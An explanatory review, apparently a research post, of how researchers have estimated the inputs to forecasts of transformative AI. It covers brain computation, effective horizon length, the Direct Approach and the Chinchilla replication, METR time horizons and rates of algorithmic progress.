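| Brain computation | Most important to get right | Carlsmith, while she was preparing her report | Cotra said so |
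| Effective horizon length | Second most important, and unstudied | Nobody directly by 2021; Epoch estimated the training requirement by another route in 2023 | Funding and staff |
| Algorithmic progress | Least known of the other three | An unnamed grantee, then Epoch from 2022 | Cotra said so for the grantee; funding and staff for Epoch |
| Hardware | Wanted to know where progress would stop | Epoch, on the limits of chips' energy efficiency, in 2023 | Funding and staff |
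| Spending | Wanted a model of firms' incentives | Epoch, on the cost of training runs in 2023 and with GATE in 2025 | Funding and staff; Epoch said it was building on Davidson's model |

Research effort doesn't follow her ranking. Horizon length came second on her list and dominated the uncertainty, yet researchers worked more steadily on algorithms, hardware and spending. Those inputs have records that researchers can consult and add to every year, such as what a chip cost in 2015 or how much computation a 2012 result would take today. There is no such record of the effective horizon length of a transformative model, and the puzzle-game test would have given only indirect evidence about it. Horizon length also has little trend to study, and Epoch set out to study trends.

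Researchers seem to have chosen inputs that were easier to study. That may have been the right choice, because a sensitivity analysis doesn't account for how likely anyone is to learn an input's true value.

### Choosing questions by how far they would move a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament behind *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, takes this into account with conditional trees, which start from forecasters instead of equations. For each candidate question, a forecaster estimates how likely each answer is and how likely she would then consider the main event. The most useful questions are those whose answers she expects to change her forecast the most. Each answer can then branch into further questions.

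Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. A successful study of horizon length would move her to 65% or 15%, with equal odds, but she gives the study only a one in ten chance of producing a usable answer. A study of algorithmic progress would move her only to 50% or 30%, but it is almost certain to work. One way to compare the studies is by the average squared change in her forecast, which is the Var(E[G | X]) term in the law of total variance. The horizon study scores 0.1 × 25² = 62.5, and the algorithms study scores 10² = 100. She should fund the algorithms study, even though learning the horizon length would change her forecast more. If she gave the horizon study a one in five chance of working, it would score 125 and she should fund it instead.

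Conditional trees can also include factors that a model leaves out. This matters because the tournament's forecasters expected transformative AI later than Cotra's model predicted when it used their own forecasts as inputs. Some of their doubts must therefore have been about her training requirement, or about something her model doesn't contain, such as regulation or slow adoption of new technology. Better data on algorithms, hardware and spending wouldn't have settled those doubts, and a sensitivity analysis of her model couldn't have identified the ones about factors outside it.

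The method's weakness is that forecasters have to predict their own reactions. Someone who says that a result would move her from 40% to 65% may find reasons to move only to 45% when it arrives. Forecasters also can't score a question that nobody has thought of, so conditional trees are no better than a sensitivity analysis at revealing a missing feedback like the one in the simulated climate.

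## The computation needed to train transformative AI

### How much computation a brain performs

Joe Carlsmith, the colleague who studied brain computation for Cotra, consulted more than thirty experts and published his results as *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measured computing power in FLOP per second mainly because Cotra's framework needed that figure. But her model was not the only reason for the investigation. Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy, with prompting it.

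Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. The minimum is harder to find. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but you don't know whether fewer would work. The true requirement could therefore be lower than all of his estimates.

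Carlsmith relied most on counting the signals between neurons, the argument behind Cotra's central figure. He thought a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, slower than many earlier estimates assumed, so about 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP per signal, and he allowed up to a hundred in case synapses are more complicated, for a total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. That is a hundred to a million FLOP per second for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons, enough for fairly detailed models of when a neuron fires.

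The brain may also process information in ways that this sum leaves out. Glial cells, which support neurons, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy, so they probably don't do most of the brain's processing. Electrical synapses, which are direct channels between cells, are harder to dismiss. One expert suggested that a model should update them at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each would need about a thousand times as much computation as an ordinary synapse that fires once a second. Carlsmith guessed that electrical synapses add little to the total, mostly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

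Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a summary of the longer study, also gives the results of his other methods.

| Method | Estimate for the whole brain, per second |
|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP |
| Retina, from Hans Moravec's estimate | 1e12 to 1e15 calculations |
| Retina, from recent neural networks | 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP |
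| Visual cortex, from image classifiers | 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP |
| Communication between cells, compared with supercomputers | 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP |
| Energy limit | about 7e21 FLOP at most |

Two estimates of the retina's computation differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Moravec, a robotics researcher, assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, which takes about 1e9 calculations a second. Newer neural networks predict the retina's output better, but they use 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP per second, which may be much more than the task requires. Carlsmith multiplied both figures by 1e3 to 1e6 to cover the whole brain, depending on whether he compared the retina and brain by mass, neurons, energy or something else. The better models therefore raised the estimate without making it more precise.

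The energy limit follows from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. An ordinary FLOP erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts couldn't perform more than about 7e21 FLOP per second. The limit isn't strict, because the brain may not work through operations of that kind.

Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's task performance, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He described the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. He also suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

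Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computation spans four orders of magnitude, about twice the uncertainty that Cotra mentioned to Filan. In her neural network anchors, those four orders become about seven orders of training computation, as much as the difference between her short and long horizons. Whether brain computation matters as much as horizon length therefore depends on how much you trust Carlsmith's central estimate, and he made only modest claims for it. He gave Cotra a well-documented centre for her distribution, but he didn't narrow the range.

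### What a longer horizon costs

Cotra told Filan that studying effective horizon length would be the most valuable thing scaling-law researchers could do for forecasting timelines. The length of a task alone doesn't determine its effective horizon length. Cotra gives the example of a model that handles customer service calls. Much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that after every word, so its effective horizon may be shorter than a call.

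She also separated two problems that machine learning researchers tend to lump together as noise. The first is infrequent feedback. A model that learns to classify images but finds out whether it was right only one time in ten needs many more images, but it can process them in parallel. The second is delayed feedback. A model that has to walk to the kitchen, make coffee and pour it into a cup gets perfectly clear feedback, but only after it has done every step in order. Processing more examples at once doesn't shorten that sequence, so the trainer has to invent rewards for the intermediate steps.

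Hilton, Tang and Schulman ran an experiment on horizon length at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). They thank Cotra, among others, for discussions and advice, and discuss in one section what their results mean for her report. This is better evidence of her influence than a shared funder would be, though it doesn't prove that she prompted the experiment.

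Their model looks at a random handwritten digit, names it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. No guess affects which digit comes next, so the real horizon is a single step. The researchers then lengthened the horizon artificially by making the training algorithm also credit earlier guesses for each reward. With a horizon h of 1, only the guess that earned the reward gets credit. As they raised h to 256, the model had to learn even though more and more of the credit went to guesses unrelated to the reward.

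They worked out mathematically that the number of guesses needed to reach a given accuracy should follow a straight line:

guesses needed = a + b × h

The constant a is roughly the number of guesses the task requires when credit goes to the guess that earned it, and b is the number of extra guesses needed for each step of horizon. Both depend on the size of the model and the target accuracy. The researchers then measured how many guesses it took to reach 99% accuracy. The results followed the line closely, though less well for large models and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of guesses fell as h rose, which the researchers attributed to badly tuned settings.

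Hilton and colleagues think this both supports and refines Cotra's formula, in which training computation is proportional to the horizon. The refinement could matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a is a thousand times as large as b. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 would then increase the computation by about 10%, whereas Cotra's formula increases it a hundredfold. Lengthening it from one to a billion, the range between Cotra's shortest and longest horizons, would increase the computation a millionfold instead of a billionfold. Nobody knows how large a is for realistic tasks, and the researchers said it was unclear whether a is ever small enough to ignore.

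The experiment also tested the easier of Cotra's two problems. Giving credit to the wrong guesses adds noise that a trainer can cancel by processing more examples in parallel, as with the image classifier. The coffee problem can't arise when each digit is unrelated to the last. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they left out exploration (finding out which actions earn any reward at all) and curricula that start with easier tasks. They confirmed that the arithmetic works in a simple case, but showed little about how much computation a task needs when feedback arrives only after a month of work.

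Their comparisons between games are closer to what Cotra needed, but harder to interpret. A model of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on the strategy game Dota 2 as on the digit-naming task with a horizon of 1. Horizon length is a plausible reason for the difference, but Dota 2 also differs from naming digits in many other ways.

Hilton and colleagues estimated how quickly the best model size grows with the computation budget. Their exponents ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, and Cotra's α of 0.8 is equivalent to about 0.56 on this scale. Training a model a thousand times as large takes about 6,000 times as much computation with an exponent of 0.8, and about 30 million times as much with an exponent of 0.4. They warned against taking their exponents literally, and noted that Cotra's method extrapolates so far that small errors in the exponent matter a great deal.

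Cotra's lifetime anchor includes a factor of 1,000 to allow for machines needing more examples than children. By a crude estimate, even an infinitely large model would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 practice as a person to reach the same level, which puts Cotra's factor at the top of the range. That estimate is for models trained from scratch, and the gap should be smaller for models that have already learned from other data.

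Later researchers have used the result for other purposes. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training better AI agents, cites it to support matching the number of turns an agent may take to its current ability, instead of always allowing the maximum. This reduces the computation needed to learn long tasks, an effect Hilton and colleagues left out. But the paper doesn't estimate what horizon a transformative model would need.

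### From prediction error to an upper bound

Epoch AI tried to estimate the training requirement without using the brain or effective horizon length. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published the method, the Direct Approach, in 2023. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* then combined the method with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI would arrive.

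The method starts from how well language models predict text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and its loss measures how badly it does on average. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. It is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built to test it:

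L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error that shrinks as the model and its training data grow. DeepMind's values were A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, those two terms add up to about 0.25.

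Barnett and Besiroglu then asked how much text someone would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely each token would be from either source. Each token of human text moves her odds towards the right answer, and the average change in the natural logarithm of the odds equals the remaining error. If she starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure, the odds must reach nine to one. The natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2, so

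tokens needed = 2.2 / remaining error

By this calculation, the ideal judge would recognize Chinchilla's text as machine-written after about nine tokens. Human judges are slower, so Epoch AI multiplies the number by a slowdown factor with a median of 53. A person would then need about 470 tokens, or 350 words.

The next input is the length of text a system must write convincingly to count as transformative. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the test, because a system whose papers can't be distinguished from a scientist's could probably automate science, which would transform the economy. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. Epoch AI polled its staff and settled on an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required length, with a median of about 21,000.

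If a human judge needs 21,000 tokens, then an ideal judge needs about 400, and the remaining error must be about 0.0055, a forty-fifth of Chinchilla's. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so reaching this error takes about 3e34 FLOP with the most efficient combination of model size and data. Cotra's median for medium horizons is also 3e34 FLOP, although she used a completely different method.

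Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound. A system whose writing can pass for a scientist's over the length of a paper can presumably do science, but a system might do excellent science even if its writing is easy to tell from a scientist's. It might also transform the economy in some other way. To turn the bound into an estimate, Epoch AI shifted the whole distribution towards 1e25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time. The shift reduced each value's distance from 1e25, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of the original, which moves 3e34 to about 5e31. Epoch AI also lowered the probability of small requirements, since nobody had yet trained a transformative model with 1e25 FLOP.

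### How wide the bound is

The Direct Approach's estimate is extremely sensitive to how much text must be convincing. With DeepMind's exponents, the computation grows as the number of tokens to the power of 6.5 (1/0.34 + 1/0.28). Requiring ten times as much convincing text therefore multiplies the computation by about three million, whereas making the horizon ten times as long in Cotra's formula multiplies it by ten.

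The staff poll's range for the threshold covers two orders of magnitude, which alone produces a range of about 13 orders of magnitude in the training requirement. Adding the uncertainty about the slowdown factor gives an 80% range of roughly 18 orders before Epoch AI's adjustments. Cotra's anchors covered 22. Replacing her biological inputs with measured scaling laws therefore didn't make the requirement much more certain, because the estimate still depended on the threshold and the slowdown factor, which nobody had measured.

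*Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), by Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, tested how this affects the dates. The table's middle column follows from the exponent of 6.5, and the dates come from the group's runs of the full model.

| Change | Orders of magnitude added, before adjustments | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2033 |
| Human judges are 5 to 100 times slower than ideal, not 6.6 to 433 | 2.5 | 2039 |
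| The model must be convincing for ten times as much text | 6.5 | 2057 |
| Human judges are only 2 to 5 times slower than ideal | 8 | 2076 |

Convergence Analysis had no strong views about either input, but didn't find any of these values wildly implausible. Changes in the other direction made much less difference, and none moved the median earlier than 2025, because the model assumes transformative AI hadn't already arrived.

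At least one of these inputs could be measured. Barnett and Besiroglu described a possible experiment to measure the slowdown factor, which is how much more text human judges need than an ideal judge does. But Epoch AI still uses its staff poll for this factor in its interactive model, and calls the factor perhaps the most subjective input of all.

The forecast has moved several years earlier anyway. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the May 2023 version gave a median of 2036. Convergence Analysis used a median of 2033, and the version now on Epoch AI's site gives 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI's list of changes includes a bug fix, the adjustment for the upper bound, and new figures for spending and algorithmic progress, but no new measurement of human judges.

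Forecasters outside Epoch AI were also unconvinced. With superforecasters' values for some of the inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when the tournament's organisers asked them directly. For the tournament's experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. As with Cotra's model, much of the disagreement must be about the training requirement or things the model leaves out.

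### The attempt to replicate the Chinchilla law

The scaling law seemed to be the best-supported part of the Direct Approach, since DeepMind had fitted it to hundreds of training runs. In April 2024, Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI published an attempt to replicate it. According to Convergence Analysis, they couldn't get the original data, so they read the values off a graph in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula.

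DeepMind's version of the formula didn't fit these values. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on about 20. The refitted formula is consistent with 20. DeepMind's error bars were also far too narrow. Epoch AI estimated that error bars that narrow would require about 600,000 data points, and that DeepMind probably had around 400. Reading points off a graph lost some information, but Epoch AI didn't think this could explain the mismatch.

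The new values are A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The change in β matters most, because it means extra data reduces the error faster than DeepMind thought. With the same threshold and slowdown factor, the requirement falls from about 3e34 to 4e31 FLOP, between two and three orders of magnitude.

Convergence Analysis ran both sets of values through a version of the model that Epoch AI released as code. This version's settings differ from the interactive model's, so its dates are later, but the effect is in the same direction. The median requirement fell from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The probability of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%, while the probability by 2100 rose only from 83% to 89%.

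The replication mainly moved the estimate, but it also narrowed the range a little. With the new exponents, the computation grows as the number of tokens to the power of about 5.6 instead of 6.5, so the same inputs from the polls give an 80% range of about 15 orders of magnitude instead of 18. But the fit, which is the measured part of the model, turned out to be less certain than it had seemed. Epoch AI left out five outlying data points, and putting them back lowers the requirement by another order of magnitude, to about 3e30.

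All these calculations also extrapolate the law far beyond its data. Chinchilla took about 6e23 FLOP to train, and a requirement of 4e31 is almost eight orders of magnitude larger. DeepMind's models learned from internet text, and the law may not hold for scientific writing or for abilities well above those of these models.

### From training requirements to task time horizons

Two related posts better show what people believed after allowing for the bound being too high. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives a central estimate of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper limit of about 1e40. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, the post's author centres the requirement on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is roughly normal, the middle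 95% runs from 1e26 to 1e38. This is narrower than Cotra's range, but much of the difference comes from the author's judgement about how far to lower the bound.

Many forecasters have since stopped relying on a training requirement. They extend the trend in METR's task time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete, to estimate when it will reach a length that seems sufficient for some milestone. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, for example, estimate in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. This revives the approach that Cotra had rejected because nobody agreed on how to measure what AI systems can do. The time horizon partly addresses that objection, because researchers can record how many hours a task takes a skilled person.

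Estimates of the new input also vary widely. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and about 196 days since 2019. In March it corrected an error that had inflated the values for recent models by up to 20%, and in May it said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or 1.7 years at the fastest of METR's rates and 3.7 years at the slowest, if the trend continues past the lengths METR can reliably measure.

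Forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon transformative AI requires. At the same rates, a horizon of a working month would take 0.8 or 1.8 years to reach, and a horizon of a decade would take 2.5 or 5.5 years. Nobody has measured this threshold either. It plays much the same role as the amount of convincing text in the Direct Approach, but the forecast is far less sensitive to it, because a horizon ten times as long takes only 3.3 more doublings.

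For the most part, researchers redefined the training requirement before they had narrowed it. The central estimate did fall, by two or three orders of magnitude from Cotra's medium-horizon median to the later estimate of 1e32. But Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation remained wide, and nobody measured how much computation it takes to learn a realistic long task. Forecasters may never need those answers if the time horizon keeps doubling at roughly METR's rates. If the trend breaks, they will have to go back to estimating how much more computation is needed, with a range that still covers at least ten orders of magnitude.

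## How fast algorithms improve

In the bio anchors report, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Cotra trusted this figure less than her figures for hardware prices and spending. Since 2022, researchers have published at least nine more estimates of the rate, with central values ranging from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 57 a year. Some of that spread is real uncertainty, and the rest arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean several different quantities.

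### The image-recognition estimate and Cotra's discount

The OpenAI work on image recognition that Cotra relied on is Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown chose a fixed target: the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of newer classifiers, mostly from published code, and counted the computation each one used before it matched AlexNet:

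training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes through the data

Six networks, including AlexNet, held the record for the smallest total computation at some point between 2012 and 2019. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet. EfficientNet, the last of the six, needed 44 times less, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and each pass took half as much computation. Over the seven years, the computation needed halved about every 16 months, falling by a factor of 1.7 each year.

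The result depends slightly on the accuracy chosen as the target. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold, which is still a factor of 1.6 a year. When the target was the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network, the halving time was 17 months. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in three years, or about fourfold a year.

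Cotra assumed a halving every two to three years rather than every 16 months. Over a decade, halving every 16 months reduces the compute requirement 180-fold, while halving every two and a half years reduces it 16-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, gives one of her reasons. Researchers measure progress on the same benchmarks they are trying to do better on. Someone who designs an image classifier can test it on ImageNet and keep whatever works. Nobody can test a design on a transformative task like this, so progress there may be slower.

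Hernandez and Brown, by contrast, expected their figure to understate progress. They measured savings only from the point when AlexNet had reached the target, and the work that first makes something possible may save far more computation. They guessed that a scaled-up version of a 2013 game-playing program could easily have needed a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Nobody has built transformative AI yet either, so their argument applies to it at least as directly as Cotra's does. When she chose her number, no measurement could show which effect was larger.

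### Telling better algorithms from bigger computers

Later researchers mostly dropped the single target and fitted statistical models to many networks at once. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much image classifiers gain from extra computation and from being newer. They found that being a year newer helped about as much as having 2.5 times the computation. At that rate, the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.95 months. The 95% interval ran from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or a yearly improvement factor between 1.4 and 10. It includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and, barely, a halving time of two years, the fast end of Cotra's assumption.

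Ho, Besiroglu and others then studied text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Thompson, the MIT researcher whose grants Open Philanthropy recommended, was one of them. They started from the kind of scaling law that the Direct Approach uses and let better algorithms stretch both the parameters and the data:

L = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

L, N and D are the error, parameters and training tokens, as before. t is the year, and a and b are the rates at which each parameter and each token become more useful. Since training computation is proportional to N × D, the computation needed for a given error falls at the rate a + b. Fitting the equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The computation needed therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, which people usually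 round to 3.

The interval was much too narrow. Epoch AI's review repeats the central estimate of 3 but gives an interval of 1.5 to 64, calculated from updated data. Small changes to the fitting procedure could also reverse the estimate of how the gain splits between parameters and data.

Computation and algorithms improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. A model from 2023 is better than one from 2018 for both reasons, and the records don't show what the 2018 methods would have achieved with 2023 levels of computation. The 2024 study also assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* recounts that DeepSeek's v3 was the best open pretrained model of its time, although it used a tenth of the computation of the next best, Llama 3. If the developers with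 the best methods also tend to use the most computation, the fit overstates the effect of computation and understates that of methods. If the developers that use the most computation use it wastefully, the error goes the other way. Parker Whitfill raised this problem and argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study's. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker later also estimated threefold growth a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

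Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the contribution of computation separately. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the gain from extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they needed families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods at several sizes. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta's Llama series. Once k is known, the yearly saving in computation is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the rise in b over a year.

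A rough calculation shows how much the estimated saving in computation from better algorithms depends on k. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, an increase of 1.41 in its natural logarithm. With Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168, computation accounts for 0.24 of the 0.55 units. The remaining 0.31 must come from algorithms, which implies a yearly saving of about sixfold, the same as Ho and colleagues' central estimate. With the k of 0.20 from Llama 2, the saving is about fourfold, and with the k of 0.12 from Llama 3.1 it is about 24-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate fourfold and 20-fold for those two families.

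The estimate therefore relies on twelve models from one company. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value, but they couldn't explain it and had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, their intervals range from no progress to a 50-fold saving each year.

### Catching up with a model that already exists

The fastest estimates come from a method much closer to Hernandez and Brown's. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher set a threshold every five points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The median slope for 2023 to 2025 was a 16-fold reduction in training computation a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted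 most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

The slopes for individual thresholds ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less computation. Algorithms don't improve that much in a week, and the line started too high because Grok 3 had used a lot of computation for its score. A commenter suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 caused the high overall result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the wide spread of slopes showed the method was unreliable.

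Scher's own overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He called this catch-up progress, the speed at which developers can match an ability that somebody else has already reached. Later developers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the model it learned from, with 3% of the training computation. The small model's total leaves out the computation used to train the large one. Scher's totals also leave out the computation that newer models use to reason before they answer, which can substitute for training.

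A timeline model needs a different number because it estimates how much computation the first transformative model will take, and that model will have no stronger one to learn from. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it doesn't raise the highest level a developer can reach with a given budget. Putting Scher's 16 or 57 into Cotra's model would therefore be a mistake. His estimates are more useful to a government that wants to know how soon a dangerous ability will spread, and *The Closing Window* (2026) uses a range of 3 to 60 for that purpose.

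Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving out distilled models, but developers often don't say whether they used distillation. So their sixfold estimate probably includes some catch-up progress too.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead of fitting curves to other people's models. Most of them work in Thompson's group at MIT. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures funded the study, so the money that followed Cotra's report paid for at least one direct investigation of how fast algorithms improve.

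"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examined which inventions produced the 22,000-fold reduction in training computation that Ho, Besiroglu and others reported for 2012 to 2023. The researchers trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) to Transformers, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested improvements still brought the total to less than 100-fold.

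Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. It needed 7.9 times less computation to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The reason is that its error falls faster as computation increases. If the reducible part of an LSTM's error falls as C^(−p) and a Transformer's falls as C^(−q), where C is the training computation, then

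computation saved ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

The saving is the same at every budget when p and q are equal, but it grows with the budget when q is larger, even if nobody changes the algorithm.

When the results are extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3e22 FLOP, LSTMs need 352 times as much compute as the early Transformers. Training Transformers on more data for their size, as the Chinchilla law recommends, reduces compute by another factor of 3.7, and this saving also depends on scale. All other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the savings come to about 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year. A 22,000-fold saving over the same period is 2.5-fold a year, so the annual rates are much closer than the totals.

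For a small training run of 1e16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain may be only 20-fold. Over eleven years that is about 1.3-fold a year, the same as Cotra's assumption.

The measured rate also depends on which algorithm you compare with. Suppose developers keep training the same modern Transformer while their budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. Their algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because each larger budget increases the Transformer's advantage. They don't improve at all after the first year if the comparison is with a standard Transformer. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows that the developers are not using any new algorithms.

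This is a problem for timeline models, which multiply growth in computation by growth in algorithmic efficiency as though the two were independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method of estimating algorithmic progress to the way economists estimate productivity, as whatever growth the measured inputs don't explain. It then considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computation to use them, so even a sudden leap in algorithms achieves little until budgets grow to match. If the true relationship is close to this, a slowdown in spending would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who lowered only the spending trend would predict dates that are too early.

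The exact numbers are less certain. The LSTM experiments used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the result is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might shrink the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. This supports the general finding more than the figure of 2.1.

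### Better data and post-training

In a review, Ho asks whether algorithms have changed enough to explain the faster estimates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would use computation about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, yet the two designs aren't very different. Scale explains some of this discrepancy, and training data probably explains much of the rest.

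Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages with little filtering, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that its developers made to raise benchmark scores. Llama 2 can probably answer more questions about obscure internet forums from 2008, but no benchmark tests this. Studies based on benchmarks count all of Qwen3's advantage as a reduction in the computation needed, whatever its cause.

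Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They combined successive training recipes, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2, with successive public datasets, from web pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered collection from across the web. On a simple reading of their results, better data produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. But their experiment was fairly small, and it covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

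Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also found slow progress, estimating that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size are fixed. If total progress in pretraining is threefold a year and the two effects multiply, data would contribute about 1.9-fold a year. This is a rough estimate, because a better algorithm may also change how much a model gains from better data.

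Data progress makes Cotra's discount look more reasonable. If developers improve benchmark scores largely by collecting material that resembles the benchmarks, the saving in compute may not carry over to work that nobody has collected examples of. The data also costs money. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and none of that spending appears in a count of FLOP.

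Post-training is even harder to measure. It covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including training it to reason before it answers. Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models' gains on some mathematics and science benchmarks matched what a tenfold increase in training computation would have given. Developers publish too little about their post-training computation for anyone to work out a yearly trend.

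Measurements from OpenAI suggest that this gap is serious. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's pretrained models predict text kept out of their training. The error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored hardly better than GPT-4, which implies that most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training. A change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Even so, a study of pretraining alone would have missed much of the improvement in those years.

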